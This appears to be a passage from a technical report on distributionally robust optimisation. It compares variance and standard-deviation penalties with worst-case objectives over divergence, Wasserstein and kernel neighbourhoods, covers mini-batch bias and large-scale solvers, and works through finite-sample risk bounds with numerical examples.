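At δ = 0.1, the skewness term removes nearly all the error. At δ = 1 it makes the approximation much worse, and at δ = 2 both approximations exceed the largest loss in the sample. Adding more terms helps only when δ is small enough for the early terms to dominate.

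The variance also doesn't distinguish between a model whose unusual example is hard and one whose unusual example is easy. Adding 2 to the five losses gives 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, and reflecting these about their mean gives 6, 5, 5, 4 and 0. Both sets have mean 4 and variance 4.4, so at δ = 1 the variance formula gives 6.2 for both. The exact KL values are 6.42 for the first and 5.02 for the second.

For a hard KL radius, Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived the exact worst case and its expansion. Let ψ(β) be the logarithm of the average of exp(βℓ). The worst-case weights are again exponential, with β chosen so that they use up the whole radius:

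βψ′(β) − ψ(β) = r, worst case = ψ′(β).

Expanding both equations for small r gives

worst case = m + √(2r) · s + r · μ₃/(3s²) + terms of order r^(3/2).

Lam writes η for r, but in this report's notation the matching chi-square radius is η = 2r. The skewness term changes the penalty by a proportion of roughly √η/6 times the skewness, which is the skewness divided by 3√n when η = 4/n, corresponding to two standard errors.

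A classifier with a 1% error rate has 0/1 losses with a skewness of about 9.8. At n = 1,000 and η = 0.004, the standard-deviation formula gives a worst-case error rate of 1.63%, while the exact KL value is 1.69%. The exact penalty, meaning the increase over 1%, is therefore about 10% larger than the approximation, a difference that hardly matters for most purposes.

At a larger radius it does matter. Suppose the tilt multiplies the weight of each error by 11 relative to each correct answer. The error rate rises to exactly 10%, with relative weights of 10 on the errors and about 0.91 on the rest, and the divergence used is

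0.1 · log 10 + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) ≈ 0.144.

The standard-deviation formula gives 6.3% at that radius, so it misses about two fifths of the increase. Adding the skewness term gives 11.1%, which is too high. If a classifier is wrong half the time, its losses have no skewness, and the standard-deviation formula gives 76.9% at the same radius, against a true value of 76.2%.

Lam's theorem requires exp(βℓ) to have a finite average for β near 0, which rules out heavy-tailed populations. A lognormal loss has a finite variance but fails this requirement, and its worst case over a KL neighbourhood of the population is infinite at any positive radius. In a sample, the worst case can't exceed the largest loss, but it keeps growing as more data brings in more extreme losses. Wu and colleagues recommend Cressie–Read divergences for heavy-tailed data. If the population losses are instead normally distributed,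 all the terms after the variance vanish and the KL worst case equals the penalised objective at every radius.

Lam developed the expansion for simulations, where the quantity of interest might be the waiting time of the hundredth customer in a queue. If the same uncertain distribution supplies every customer's arrival and service times, the first-order term is the standard deviation of an influence function rather than of the waiting time itself. The influence function adds up how the expected waiting time depends on each customer's draw. The usual training loss depends on one example at a time, so this complication does not arise.

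### Worst-case sensitivity and penalties other than variance

In their 2026 paper, Gotoh and colleagues give one account that covers all these cases. For a neighbourhood of size r, let V(r) be the worst-case expected loss. Worst-case sensitivity is the limit of

(V(r) − m)/g(r)

as r shrinks to zero, where g(r) is the scale on which the worst case grows. For smooth φ-divergences g(r) = √r, because a reweighting of size t costs only about t². For the other neighbourhoods in the paper g(r) = r. Under their assumptions the sensitivity is a measure of spread. It is zero only for a constant loss, it doesn't change when every loss rises by the same amount, and it doubles when every loss doubles. Choosing a neighbourhood therefore amounts to choosing which kind of spread to penalise.

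Total variation, with φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, counts how much weight has moved. Someone allowed to move an amount r would take it from the example with the lowest loss and give it to the one with the highest, so

V(r) = m + r · (ℓ_max − ℓ_min).

Gotoh and colleagues omit the ½, so they report half the range. For the five losses, the formula gives 2 + 6r, which is exact until r = 0.2, when the first example has no weight left. After that, the weight has to come from examples with a loss of 1, so each further unit of r adds 5 to the expected loss instead of 6. With 10,000 examples and distinct losses, the formula is exact only up to r = 0.0001. The penalty also depends on only two examples, so one mislabelled training example can determine it.

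Upper and lower limits on the relative weights give different penalties. If no relative weight may exceed 1 + r, the worst case for small r raises every example to that cap except the one with the smallest loss, whose weight is reduced to keep the total fixed. The penalty is r · (m − ℓ_min), where m is the mean loss and ℓ_min the smallest. If instead no relative weight may fall below 1 − r, the worst case keeps every example at that minimum and gives the remaining share r of the total weight to the largest loss. The penalty is then r · (ℓ_max − m), and the formula is exact for every r up to 1.

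A single large loss may be a poor guide, so we can add a suitable ceiling to the floor, which spreads the free weight over a fixed fraction of the worst examples. The penalty becomes r times the difference between the average loss on those examples, known as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and the overall mean. This formula is also exact for every r up to 1. For the worst 40% of the five losses, the average is 4 and the penalty is 2r.

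The choice of neighbourhood can determine whether the robust decision lies above or below the empirical optimum. Gotoh and colleagues simulated 100 demands for a product, mostly small but with an occasional very large one, and asked how many units a seller should order. The empirical optimum was 24. A chi-square neighbourhood with η = 3.4 raised the order to 44, which shortened the upper tail of the costs. A cap of 1.45 on the relative weights lowered the order to 18, which shortened the lower tail and lengthened the upper one. Measured by the standard deviation of the costs, the order of 18 was less robust than the empirical optimum.

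### Wasserstein neighbourhoods

Penalties for reweighting depend only on the losses in the sample. Because a Wasserstein neighbourhood lets the examples move, its penalty depends on how steeply the loss changes with the input. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. If the loss is convex in the data, its slope is bounded and the data may move anywhere in the space, Kuhn and colleagues show that

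worst case = m + r · Lip(ℓ),

where Lip(ℓ), the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with distance. This is exact at every radius. The proof moves a small fraction q of the probability a distance r/q in the steepest direction. The average distance is r however small q is, and as q shrinks the average loss rises by an amount approaching r · Lip(ℓ). No single distribution usually reaches the limit, because the moved probability would have to go infinitely far.

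For linear regression with absolute error, when only the inputs can change, Lip(ℓ) is a norm of the coefficient vector. It is the Euclidean norm if distance between inputs is Euclidean, and the sum of absolute coefficients if distance is the largest change in any one input. The robust objective is then the average absolute error plus a norm penalty that doesn't depend on loss variance. A model that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss variance, but it can still have large coefficients and therefore a large Wasserstein penalty.

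Sometimes the penalty has no effect on the decision. In the inventory problem, the steepest slope of the cost is the same for every order between the smallest and largest observed demand, so the penalty adds the same amount to the cost of each. Over a wide range of radii, the robust order is therefore the one that ordinary optimisation would choose. Gotoh and colleagues conclude that type-1 Wasserstein may be a poor neighbourhood for this problem.

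If the loss is not convex, perturbations of the data may not reach its steepest part. For example, a loss capped at 1 cannot have a worst case above 1, but m + r · Lip(ℓ) grows without limit as r increases. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) therefore assumes that the loss attains its Lipschitz constant at infinity. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) states that the exact formula generally fails for flexible models whose form is not fixed in advance. For those models, the worst case depends heavily on where the loss is steepest.

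The type-2 distance averages squared distances and takes the square root, which makes long moves expensive. Suppose example i moves by a vector vᵢ and the loss has gradient gᵢ there. The average loss rises by about (1/n) Σ gᵢ·vᵢ, and the mean squared length of the vᵢ may not exceed r². Cauchy–Schwarz, used as before, gives

worst case ≈ m + r · √((1/n) Σ ‖gᵢ‖²).

The root mean square of the gradients replaces the standard deviation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) bounds the worst case from below by an expression of this kind minus a higher-order term in the radius r. For smooth losses, the error is of order r².

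That error can account for the whole effect of moving the examples. If a regression fits every example exactly, the gradient of its squared error is zero at each one, so the first-order penalty is zero. Moving the examples still creates prediction errors, and the worst-case mean squared error is r² times the squared length of the coefficient vector.

Huang, Li and Mao (2026), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, establish for which loss functions the worst case over many-dimensional data equals the worst case over a one-dimensional neighbourhood of the losses themselves, with the radius multiplied by a constant. For the expected loss, this exact reduction gives the mean plus a multiple of r. With the type-1 distance, a convex loss qualifies if and only if its slope is bounded. A non-convex loss also qualifies if it keeps rising at essentially its steepest rate far from the data in some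 direction, as several variants of the Huber loss do.

With any type above 1, the requirement is much stricter. From every point, moving a distance ε in the best direction must raise the loss by exactly Lip(ℓ) · ε. The only convex losses with this property are maxima of linear functions (plus constants) that all have the same steepness. Absolute error qualifies, but the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), a standard loss for classifiers, does not, because it has a flat part where a short move leaves the loss unchanged.

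These are conditions for equality at every radius and around every starting distribution, so a loss function that fails them may still give equality in a particular sample. If every training example is on the sloping part of the hinge, the type-2 formula is exact for that sample. The chi-square condition, by contrast, concerns one sample and one radius, and does not restrict the shape of the loss function.

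Huang and colleagues also find exact reductions for the square root of the mean squared loss. Under the type-2 distance, the worst-case root mean squared error of a linear regression is its sample value plus cr, where c is the steepness of the residual as a function of the data. With a sample value of 2, c = 1 and r = 0.5, the worst-case mean squared error is 2.5² = 6.25. The gradient approximation omits only the r² term and gives 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.

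In classification, the inputs may move while the labels stay fixed. Huang and colleagues require a reduction that holds for every nondecreasing risk measure of the label times the classifier's score. With Euclidean distance, the only non-constant scores for which it does are linear functions plus a constant. The familiar regularised form therefore may not hold when a neural network replaces a linear classifier.

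### Kernel distances

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, use a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and it defines a space of functions with a norm ‖·‖ that is typically larger for less smooth functions. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in expectation over all functions with norm at most 1. If the loss belongs to the space, it follows directly that

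worst case ≤ m + r · ‖ℓ‖.

The bound is loose because it ignores the requirements that probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1. It holds with equality for an easier problem in which the worst case may be any element of the function space within distance r, even one that corresponds to no probability distribution.

The chi-square ball shows how much the second requirement can matter. Take a kernel that treats each training example as completely unlike every other, and consider distributions on those n examples only. The squared kernel distance is then Σ(pᵢ − 1/n)², so a kernel ball of radius √(η/n) is exactly a chi-square ball of radius η. Staib and Jegelka's bound becomes

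m + √η · √((1/n) Σ ℓᵢ²),

with the root mean square of the losses where the exact identity has their standard deviation. For the five losses at η = 0.044 it gives 2.61, against a true worst case of 2.44. Adding a constant to every loss widens the gap, although it makes no difference to how much reweighting can raise the expected loss. Staib and Jegelka also derive a tractable approximation that generalises variance regularisation.

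The kernel ball can contain the true distribution, which a ball of reweightings usually cannot. The required radius shrinks like 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/d) for Wasserstein distance in d dimensions. However, ‖ℓ‖ is the norm of the loss, whereas standard kernel methods penalise the norm of the model, and squaring a model's error can produce a function outside the original space. For Gaussian kernels, Staib and Jegelka handle this by switching to a narrower kernel, under which the norm of a product is at most the product of the original norms.

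### The matches side by side

| Neighbourhood | Penalty added to m | Exact or approximate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball, radius η | √η · s | Exact | η ≤ s²/(m − ℓ_min)² |
| Other smooth φ-divergence, radius r | √(2r/φ″(1)) · s | Approximate | Small r, φ″(1) > 0 |
| Smooth φ-divergence, soft cost λ = 1/δ | δs²/(2φ″(1)) | Approximate in general; exact for chi-square | Small δ; for chi-square, λ ≥ (m − ℓ_min)/2 |
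| Total variation, radius r | r · (ℓ_max − ℓ_min) | Exact, then an upper bound | Exact for r ≤ 1/n |
| Relative weights at most 1 + r | r · (m − ℓ_min) | Exact, then an upper bound | Exact for r ≤ 1/(n − 1) |
| Relative weights at least 1 − r | r · (ℓ_max − m) | Exact | r ≤ 1 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein | r · Lip(ℓ) | Exact | Convex loss, bounded slope, data free to move anywhere |
| Type-2 Wasserstein | r · root mean square gradient | Approximate | Smooth loss, small r |
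| Type-2 Wasserstein | r · common steepness | Exact | Loss is a maximum of equally steep linear functions |
| Kernel distance | r · ‖ℓ‖ | Upper bound | Loss belongs to the kernel's function space |

For total variation and for the cap on relative weights, the worst case is concave in r, so a formula based on its initial slope never understates it. As in the chi-square case, it is therefore enough to check one model. If the formula is exact at the model that minimises the robust objective, that model also minimises the penalised objective. For KL, the formula can be too low for one model and too high for another, so checking it at one model doesn't show how accurate it is at the others.

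### Larger radii

An expansion describes the worst case near r = 0 and gives no information about large radii. Under the cap on relative weights, for example, compare a model whose losses are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 with one whose losses are 0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5. Both have mean 2 and smallest loss 0, so they have the same sensitivity, and their worst cases are equal up to r = 0.25, where both reach 2.5. Beyond that radius the second model's worst case stays at 2.5, while the first model's rises to 3.4 at r = 1 and 6 at r = 4. The penalty for small caps depends on the smallest loss, but under a large cap the objective is an average of the largest losses.

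Neighbourhoods whose first-order penalties agree at small radii can also contain very different distributions at larger radii. With 10,000 examples, a KL ball of radius log n ≈ 9.2 includes the weighting that puts everything on a single example. The chi-square ball that matches it to first order has η ≈ 18.4 and can put at most about 4% of the weight on any one example. Someone who needs protection against a large shift therefore has to compare the neighbourhoods at the radius they intend to use.

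## Convexity and the cost of computing each objective

Training means searching a class of models, and the search is much easier when the objective is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a method that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at an inferior solution.

The worst-case loss over weights is convex in θ if every ℓᵢ is, because Σ pᵢℓᵢ(θ) is then convex for any fixed non-negative weights, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. This argument works for every radius and every φ-divergence. It also covers Wasserstein neighbourhoods, but there the worst case can be hard to compute because the examples can move. Duchi and colleagues point out that tractable Wasserstein formulations need strict conditions on how the loss depends on the data, while reweighting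 needs only convexity in the parameters.

The mean plus √η standard deviations, m + √η · s, is also a maximum of weighted sums, but over all weights in the ball, including negative ones. This holds because, when weights may be negative, some weighting reaches the Cauchy–Schwarz bound at every radius. The argument for convexity fails on this larger set because a negative multiple of a convex loss is concave.

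### A convex function that equals a non-convex one

Duchi and Namkoong illustrate the problem with the loss |θ − X|, where X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability. The standard deviation of the loss is 0.748 at θ = 0, falls to 0.707 at θ = ±0.25, then rises to 1.414 at θ = ±2 and stays there for larger |θ|. It is not convex in θ, because a convex function cannot peak between two lower points or level off after rising.

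The penalised objective also contains the mean, which is convex and may outweigh the hump in the standard deviation. Moving θ away from 0 raises the mean at a rate of 0.2 and at first lowers the standard deviation at a rate of 0.32. The sum m + √η · s therefore has its minimum at θ = 0 when η is small, but a hump there once η exceeds 0.389. This value is also the exactness threshold at θ = 0, where the variance is 0.56 and the mean is 1.2 above the smallest loss. No other θ has a lower threshold, so the penalised and robust objectives are equal everywhere up to η = 0.389. In that range the penalised objective is convex even though the standard deviation is not.

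Above that radius, the two objectives differ near θ = 0. The data point X = 0 has loss |θ|, which is V-shaped, and a negative weight turns the V upside down. At η = 1, the penalised objective is 1.948 at θ = 0 and about 1.942 at its two minima near θ = ±0.1. The robust objective has its only minimum at θ = 0, where it is 1.887, and it is 1.895 at θ = ±0.1.

A convex function can equal a generally non-convex one here because the two are equal only where the exactness condition holds. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) states the identity with this condition, but *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) states it for every radius, without any condition. The unconditional version would make the mean plus any multiple of the standard deviation convex for every convex loss, which the example rules out.

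Linear losses are an exception. In portfolio choice the loss is −θ·rᵢ, where θ lists the holdings and rᵢ the returns in period i. The standard deviation is then √(θᵀΣθ), where Σ is the sample covariance matrix of the returns. Both the standard deviation and its square are convex in θ. A negative multiple of a linear function is still linear, so negative weights do not affect convexity. Both objectives are therefore convex at every radius, even where their values differ, and an investor has to choose between them on other grounds, such as the fact that the penalised objective sometimes falls when a loss rises.

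A non-convex problem can still be easy to solve. With a single parameter, as in the |θ − X| example, one can try a fine grid of values. A grid is impractical with thousands of parameters, but a learner can often solve the penalised problem indirectly, by minimising the robust objective and checking exactness at the solution. The problem remains difficult when this check fails.

### Computing the worst-case weights

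For a given model, the worst-case weights have a simple form. There is a cut-off c such that every example with a loss below c gets no weight, and every other example gets weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds c:

n·pᵢ = (ℓᵢ − c)₊ / [(1/n) Σ (ℓⱼ − c)₊],

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The denominator sets the scale, so that the weights sum to 1. If the ball is too small to put all the weight on the largest losses, the weights use up the whole radius, and c solves

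(1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − c)₊² = (1 + η) · [(1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − c)₊]².

One step of training then runs as follows.

1. Compute the loss of every example and sort the losses.
2. Compute running sums of the sorted losses and of their squares. These give the mean and standard deviation of the k largest losses for any k without another pass through the data.
3. Search for the cut-off and the scale, and from them compute the weights.
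4. Compute the gradient of each example's loss, form the weighted sum Σ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ), and move the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction.

For the losses 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 at η = 2, the cut-off is about 0.758. The relative weights are 0, 0.17, 0.17, 0.89 and 3.76, which give the worst case of 4.939 found earlier. The search is unnecessary when m − s/√η is no larger than the smallest loss, which is often the case. The cut-off is then m − s/√η, and the weights are those of the exact identity.

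Step 4 doesn't need to account for the way the weights change with θ. Because the weights already maximise the expected loss, a small change in them has no first-order effect. Duchi and Namkoong note that this gives the gradient when the worst-case weights are unique, which they say holds whenever the losses are not all equal. (There is one further exception: if several examples tie for the largest loss and the ball is more than big enough to put all the weight on them, many weightings are equally bad. Any of them still gives a valid subgradient, the substitute for a gradient at a kink.)

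Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and Duchi and Namkoong's search then finds the weights to accuracy ε in only about log(1/ε) · log n more operations. Levy and colleagues instead bisect on c, which takes about n log(1/ε) operations and is simpler to program. With either method, a model with d parameters typically needs on the order of nd operations for its losses and gradients, which is most of the computation when d is large. A step on the robust objective therefore takes about as much computation as a step of ERM on the full dataset. The penalised objective avoids only the sort and the search, because its weights can be computed from m and s alone.

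### The dual form

The same cut-off appears in a second expression for the robust objective, its dual form. Levy and colleagues give it as a minimum over c instead of a maximum over n weights:

worst case = minimum over c of { c + √(1 + η) · √[(1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − c)₊²] }.

A learner can minimise this over θ and c together. Replacing (ℓᵢ − c)₊² with the ordinary square (ℓᵢ − c)² makes the minimum over c exactly m + √η · s. The two objectives therefore differ only in the truncation, which explains why they differ in convexity. The truncated square preserves convexity because it never decreases as the loss rises, whereas the ordinary square decreases as the loss rises towards c.

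With a cost of λ times the divergence in place of a hard radius, the dual is

soft worst case = minimum over c of { c + λ + (1/(4λ)) · (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − c)₊² }.

This has no square root around the average, which turns out to matter when the dataset is too large to process at every step.

### Why small batches cause bias

In large-scale training, each step normally uses a small random batch of examples. The expected gradient from a batch equals the gradient on the full data for ERM, but the batch gradient is biased for both the robust objective and the standard-deviation penalty.

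When η = 0.25 and batches of two are drawn with replacement from the five losses, the standard deviation within a batch averages 1.04, compared with 2.10 for the full sample. The identity is exact in a batch of two for any η up to 1, so both objectives average 2.52 over batches, while both equal 3.05 on the full sample. Using batches of two therefore removes about half of the penalty. With batches of one, the penalty is zero and the learner is doing ERM.

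The weights are wrong too, because each example is weighted only against the others in its batch. The example with loss 2 has relative weight 1.00 in the full sample, but 1.5 when paired with an example with loss 1 and 0.5 when paired with the example with loss 6.

On average, the robust objective computed on a batch is never above its value on the full data. This is because the full objective is minimised over a single c, while each batch's objective is minimised over its own c. Levy and colleagues show that, for a batch of b examples and losses in a range of fixed width, the average shortfall is at most of order √((1 + η) log b / b) with a hard radius and 1/(λb) with the soft penalty. Up to logarithmic factors, 0/1 losses can reach these bounds.

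The bias in the variance penalty, unlike that in the standard-deviation penalty, is easy to remove. The variance within a batch averages (1 − 1/b)s², so the batch estimate of the penalty s²/(4λ) is too low by s²/(4λb) on average. Dividing the sum of squares by b − 1 instead of b removes the bias from both the value and the gradient. The soft robust objective can also avoid bias if the learner treats c as a parameter in the dual form. The objective is then an average over examples, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent applies.

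A similar approach to the hard radius gives a dual with another variable, which divides the losses and can come close to zero. Kuhn and colleagues describe stochastic gradient methods as unstable on this dual, and Levy and colleagues cite an earlier report that these methods fail to converge in practice.

### Large-scale methods

Namkoong and Duchi therefore proposed in 2016 to alternate between updating the weights and updating the model. According to Levy and colleagues, this method needs on the order of (1 + nη)/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of the minimum. If the radius η shrinks with n, as 4/n does, then nη is constant and the number of evaluations is comparable to ERM's 1/ε². If the radius is fixed, the number grows with n, and the method has no advantage over processing the full dataset at each step. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally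 Robust Optimization* (2018) instead used random subsets that grow during training so that the bias shrinks.

In 2020, Levy and colleagues removed the dependence on n for convex losses. Their first method uses a batch large enough to keep the batch bias small. Their second, a multilevel estimator, computes the gradient on a small batch and adds a random correction. The correction is the difference between the gradient on a larger batch and the average of the gradients on its two halves. Larger batches are drawn less often, and their corrections are multiplied to compensate, so the estimator has the same average as a very large batch but uses far fewer gradient evaluations on average. With the soft penalty, it needs about 1/(λε²) gradient evaluations, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For the hard radius, they obtained about η/ε³, compared with a known lower bound of η/ε², and left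 open which of the two is the number required.

The simpler method did better in their experiments. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using one dataset of handwritten and typed digits and another, ImageNet, of labelled photographs. With the soft penalty and batches of 5,000, training came within 2% of the best objective value in 16.5 minutes on ImageNet and 4.4 minutes on the digits. Using the full dataset at each step took 380 minutes on ImageNet and 37 on the digits. The multilevel estimator was too noisy to get that close in the time allowed. Batches of more than 10 examples mostly left little error in the solution, except with the hard radius on the digits. The bias in the objective's value was about as large as the theory predicts, but the minimisers of the biased and unbiased objectives were more similar than the researchers had expected.

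Later work improves on parts of this.

- *Drago* (2024) combines mini-batches with variance reduction, which reuses information from earlier steps to make the gradient estimates less noisy.
- *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) addresses Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods, where exponential weights computed within a batch are biased in the same way. Its new estimator performed about as well as Levy and colleagues' batch method at a batch size of 1,000 and typically better at 10 and 100.
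- *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) extends variance reduction to non-convex problems and includes Levy and colleagues' objective among its applications.

There is still little theoretical guidance on which batch size to use. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) gives a sample size that guarantees a robust value within ε of the population value. For losses bounded by 1 and ε = 0.1, that sample size is over 400,000 before including a logarithmic factor. Many practitioners compute the objective within each batch, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) does for its chi-square comparison.

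### When the loss is not convex

For a neural network, the individual losses are not convex in the parameters, so neither objective is convex in general. Training only the final linear layer, as Levy and colleagues did, keeps the problem convex. Without convexity, the guarantees for the robust objective are weaker. For a hard radius, *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a method whose computation per step doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. The method is guaranteed only to approach a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, and that point need not be a global minimum.

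The dual form has its own difficulties because its curvature has no fixed limit and can grow with the gradient. A step size that is safe in one region may be too large in another. *Adaptive Gradient Normalization and Independent Sampling for (Stochastic) Generalized-Smooth Optimization* (2024) addresses this by rescaling or capping the gradient, and *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) analyses a method with adaptive step sizes.

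Minimising the variance penalty directly is therefore more reasonable for neural networks than for convex models. Before the convex surrogate was introduced, Shivaswamy and Jebara had already built a boosting method for binary classifiers around a variance penalty, without a guarantee of reaching the global minimum. Computing the penalty requires no sorting or extra variable, and batches of two or more examples give an unbiased gradient for its variance form.

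The main remaining advantage of the robust objective is that its weights are never negative. Among 128 normally distributed losses, the smallest is typically about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. The standard-deviation penalty makes that example's weight negative at any η above roughly 0.15, whether or not the loss is convex.

The choice between the two methods hardly matters when the radius is chosen to suit sampling error. With 10,000 training examples and η = 4/n = 0.0004, no batch of 128 can produce a negative weight, because that requires η above 1/127. So if both methods compute their weights within the same batches, they take identical steps. Those steps are also close to ERM's, because an example three standard deviations above the batch mean gets only 6% more weight than an average one.

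## Finite-sample bounds on the expected loss

A learner who can minimise either objective still needs a reason to expect lower losses on new data than ERM would give. The learner chooses a model because its average loss is low, which tends to favour models whose average understates their expected loss. High-variance models are more prone to this because their averages can fall further below the expected loss by chance. This answers Maurer and Pontil's own objection that a high-variance average may err in either direction.

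### Confidence bounds that depend on variance

Hoeffding's inequality is the usual starting point. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the sample average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. This margin is the same for every model, so adding it to the averages leaves ERM's ranking unchanged. Bennett's inequality gives a margin that shrinks with the true loss variance, but the learner can't observe that variance. Maurer and Pontil prove a version that uses the sample variance V (with divisor n − 1), known as an empirical Bernstein bound:

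expected loss ≤ m + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The last term is needed because the sample variance can be lower than the true variance, for instance when a sample contains none of a model's rare large losses. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margins above the sample average are as follows.

| Model | V | Hoeffding margin | Empirical Bernstein margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 0.5 on every example | 0 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
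| Classifier with a 1% error rate | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
| Classifier with a 50% error rate | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.052 |

The variance-based margin is less than half of Hoeffding's for the 1% classifier and a third larger than Hoeffding's for the 50% classifier. At this sample size, the variance-based margin is narrower when V is below about 0.12.

### Sample variance penalisation

A learner comparing many models needs bounds that hold for all of them at once. With K models, replacing δ by δ/K in each bound is enough. Maurer and Pontil then propose choosing the model with the lowest upper bound, which means minimising m + k√(V/n) for some constant k. This penalty of k standard errors matches a chi-square radius of η = k²/(n − 1).

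If all the bounds hold, the chosen model's expected loss is no higher than its own upper bound, which is no higher than the best model's upper bound. The best model's upper bound is unlikely to exceed that model's expected loss by more than about twice its margin. This limit on the excess risk therefore depends on the variance of the best model, not that of the chosen model.

For infinite classes, let N be the number of models needed to approximate every model's losses on any 2n examples to within 1/n, and let L = ln(30N/δ). With k = √(18L), Maurer and Pontil's theorem gives

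excess risk ≤ √(32σ*²L/n) + 22L/(n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where σ*² is the true loss variance of the best model. If that variance is zero, only the second term remains, so the excess risk is of order 1/n for a finite class.

Their example has two models. One has a loss of 1/2 on every example. The other has a loss of 0 or 1, with mean 1/2 + ε, so it is slightly worse. ERM chooses the worse model whenever its sample average falls below 1/2. If ε is of order 1/√n, this happens with a probability that doesn't vanish as n grows, and the excess risk is then of order 1/√n. (The published proof uses a crude tail bound that covers only failures rarer than about 1 in 3,000. A normal approximation shows that common failures have the same order: at ε = 0.375/√n, ERM is wrong about 23% of the time.)

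The penalised rule selects the worse model only if that model's average loss falls k standard errors below 1/2. Minimising the chi-square worst-case loss at the matching radius selects the same model, because that radius is far below the exactness threshold of about 1.

Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that the penalty does worse than ERM when the better models have the larger variances, which they call a "somewhat unnatural situation". The same two models illustrate this if the varying model's mean is 1/2 − ε, which makes it the better choice although the penalty counts against it. The table gives each method's average excess risk at the ε least favourable to that method, calculated with the normal approximation.

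| | ERM | Penalty of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant model is better | 0.085/√n | 0.0016/√n |
| Varying model is better | 0.085/√n | 0.53/√n |

When the low-variance model is better, the penalty nearly eliminates the error, but when that model is worse, the penalty multiplies the error by about six. The possible loss is also larger than the possible gain in absolute terms. The first row also shows how to read the theorem's order 1/n bound, which can fail with probability δ. With a fixed penalty, these failures keep the average excess risk at order 1/√n, though with a tiny constant. To bring the average down to order 1/n, k² has to grow in proportion to log n.

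Maurer and Pontil expect the penalty to help when the best models still have substantial losses but those losses hardly vary. They argue that this is common when noise comes from many independent sources, each with little effect on its own. This can't happen with 0/1 losses, where an error rate of q fixes the variance at q(1 − q). The worst-case expected loss over reweightings then depends only on q and never falls as q rises, so the ERM solution also minimises the robust objective at every radius.

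### The guarantee for the robust solution

Duchi and Namkoong prove a similar bound for the minimiser of the worst case over a chi-square ball. For losses in an interval of width M, it is

expected loss of the chosen model ≤ min over θ of {expected loss of θ + 2√η · σ(θ)} + (19/6)Mη,

plus a small approximation error. Here σ(θ) is the true standard deviation of θ's loss. In their notation, the penalty inside the braces is 2√(2ρσ²/n) and the last term is 19Mρ/(3n). If the best model has zero loss variance, the excess risk is therefore of order ρ/n.

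The proof doesn't need the exactness condition, because the robust objective falls short of m + √η · s by at most Mη, and the last term of the guarantee already has that order. The guarantee therefore covers the low-variance models that Duchi and Namkoong's theorem on exact equality excludes. Duchi and Namkoong also show that every model's expected loss is at most its robust objective plus (11/6)Mη and the approximation error, so a learner who knows M can compute an upper bound from the training data.

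Bounding the loss by M rules out rare, enormous losses that the sample might miss. However, M may depend on the whole parameter set, including models nobody would choose. For linear regression with absolute error, M grows with the size of the largest coefficient vector allowed.

The theorem requires a larger radius for more complex model classes. It holds with probability at least 1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t), where N is again a covering number, and it requires ρ ≥ 9t, or η ≥ 18t/n. For the probability bound to be positive, t must exceed the logarithm of N. For linear models with d coefficients, ρ must therefore grow like d log n. Since the theorem also requires t ≥ log 12, the smallest radius it covers is about 45/n, which gives a penalty of nearly seven standard errors. People often use smaller radii in practice, as discussed later.

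For a finite class of K models with losses between 0 and 1, Maurer and Pontil's argument gives an excess risk of at most √(8σ*²L/n) + 14L/(3(n − 1)) with probability at least 1 − δ, where L = ln(6K/δ), n is the sample size and σ* is the standard deviation of the best model's loss. With 1,000 models, σ* = 0.1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.015. Adding Mη for the possible gap extends the bound to the robust solution at the matching radius.

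| Rule and proof | η | Excess risk at most |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, by Hoeffding's inequality | 0 | 0.037 |
| Standard-deviation penalty, finite-class argument | 0.0023 | 0.015 |
| Robust solution, same argument plus the gap | 0.0023 | 0.017 |
| Robust solution, Duchi and Namkoong's theorem | 0.021 | 0.096 |

Duchi and Namkoong's bound is smaller than ERM's only beyond about 770,000 examples. This is due more to the proof, which was designed for infinite classes, than to the robust method, since the third row gives a bound less than a fifth as large for the same method.

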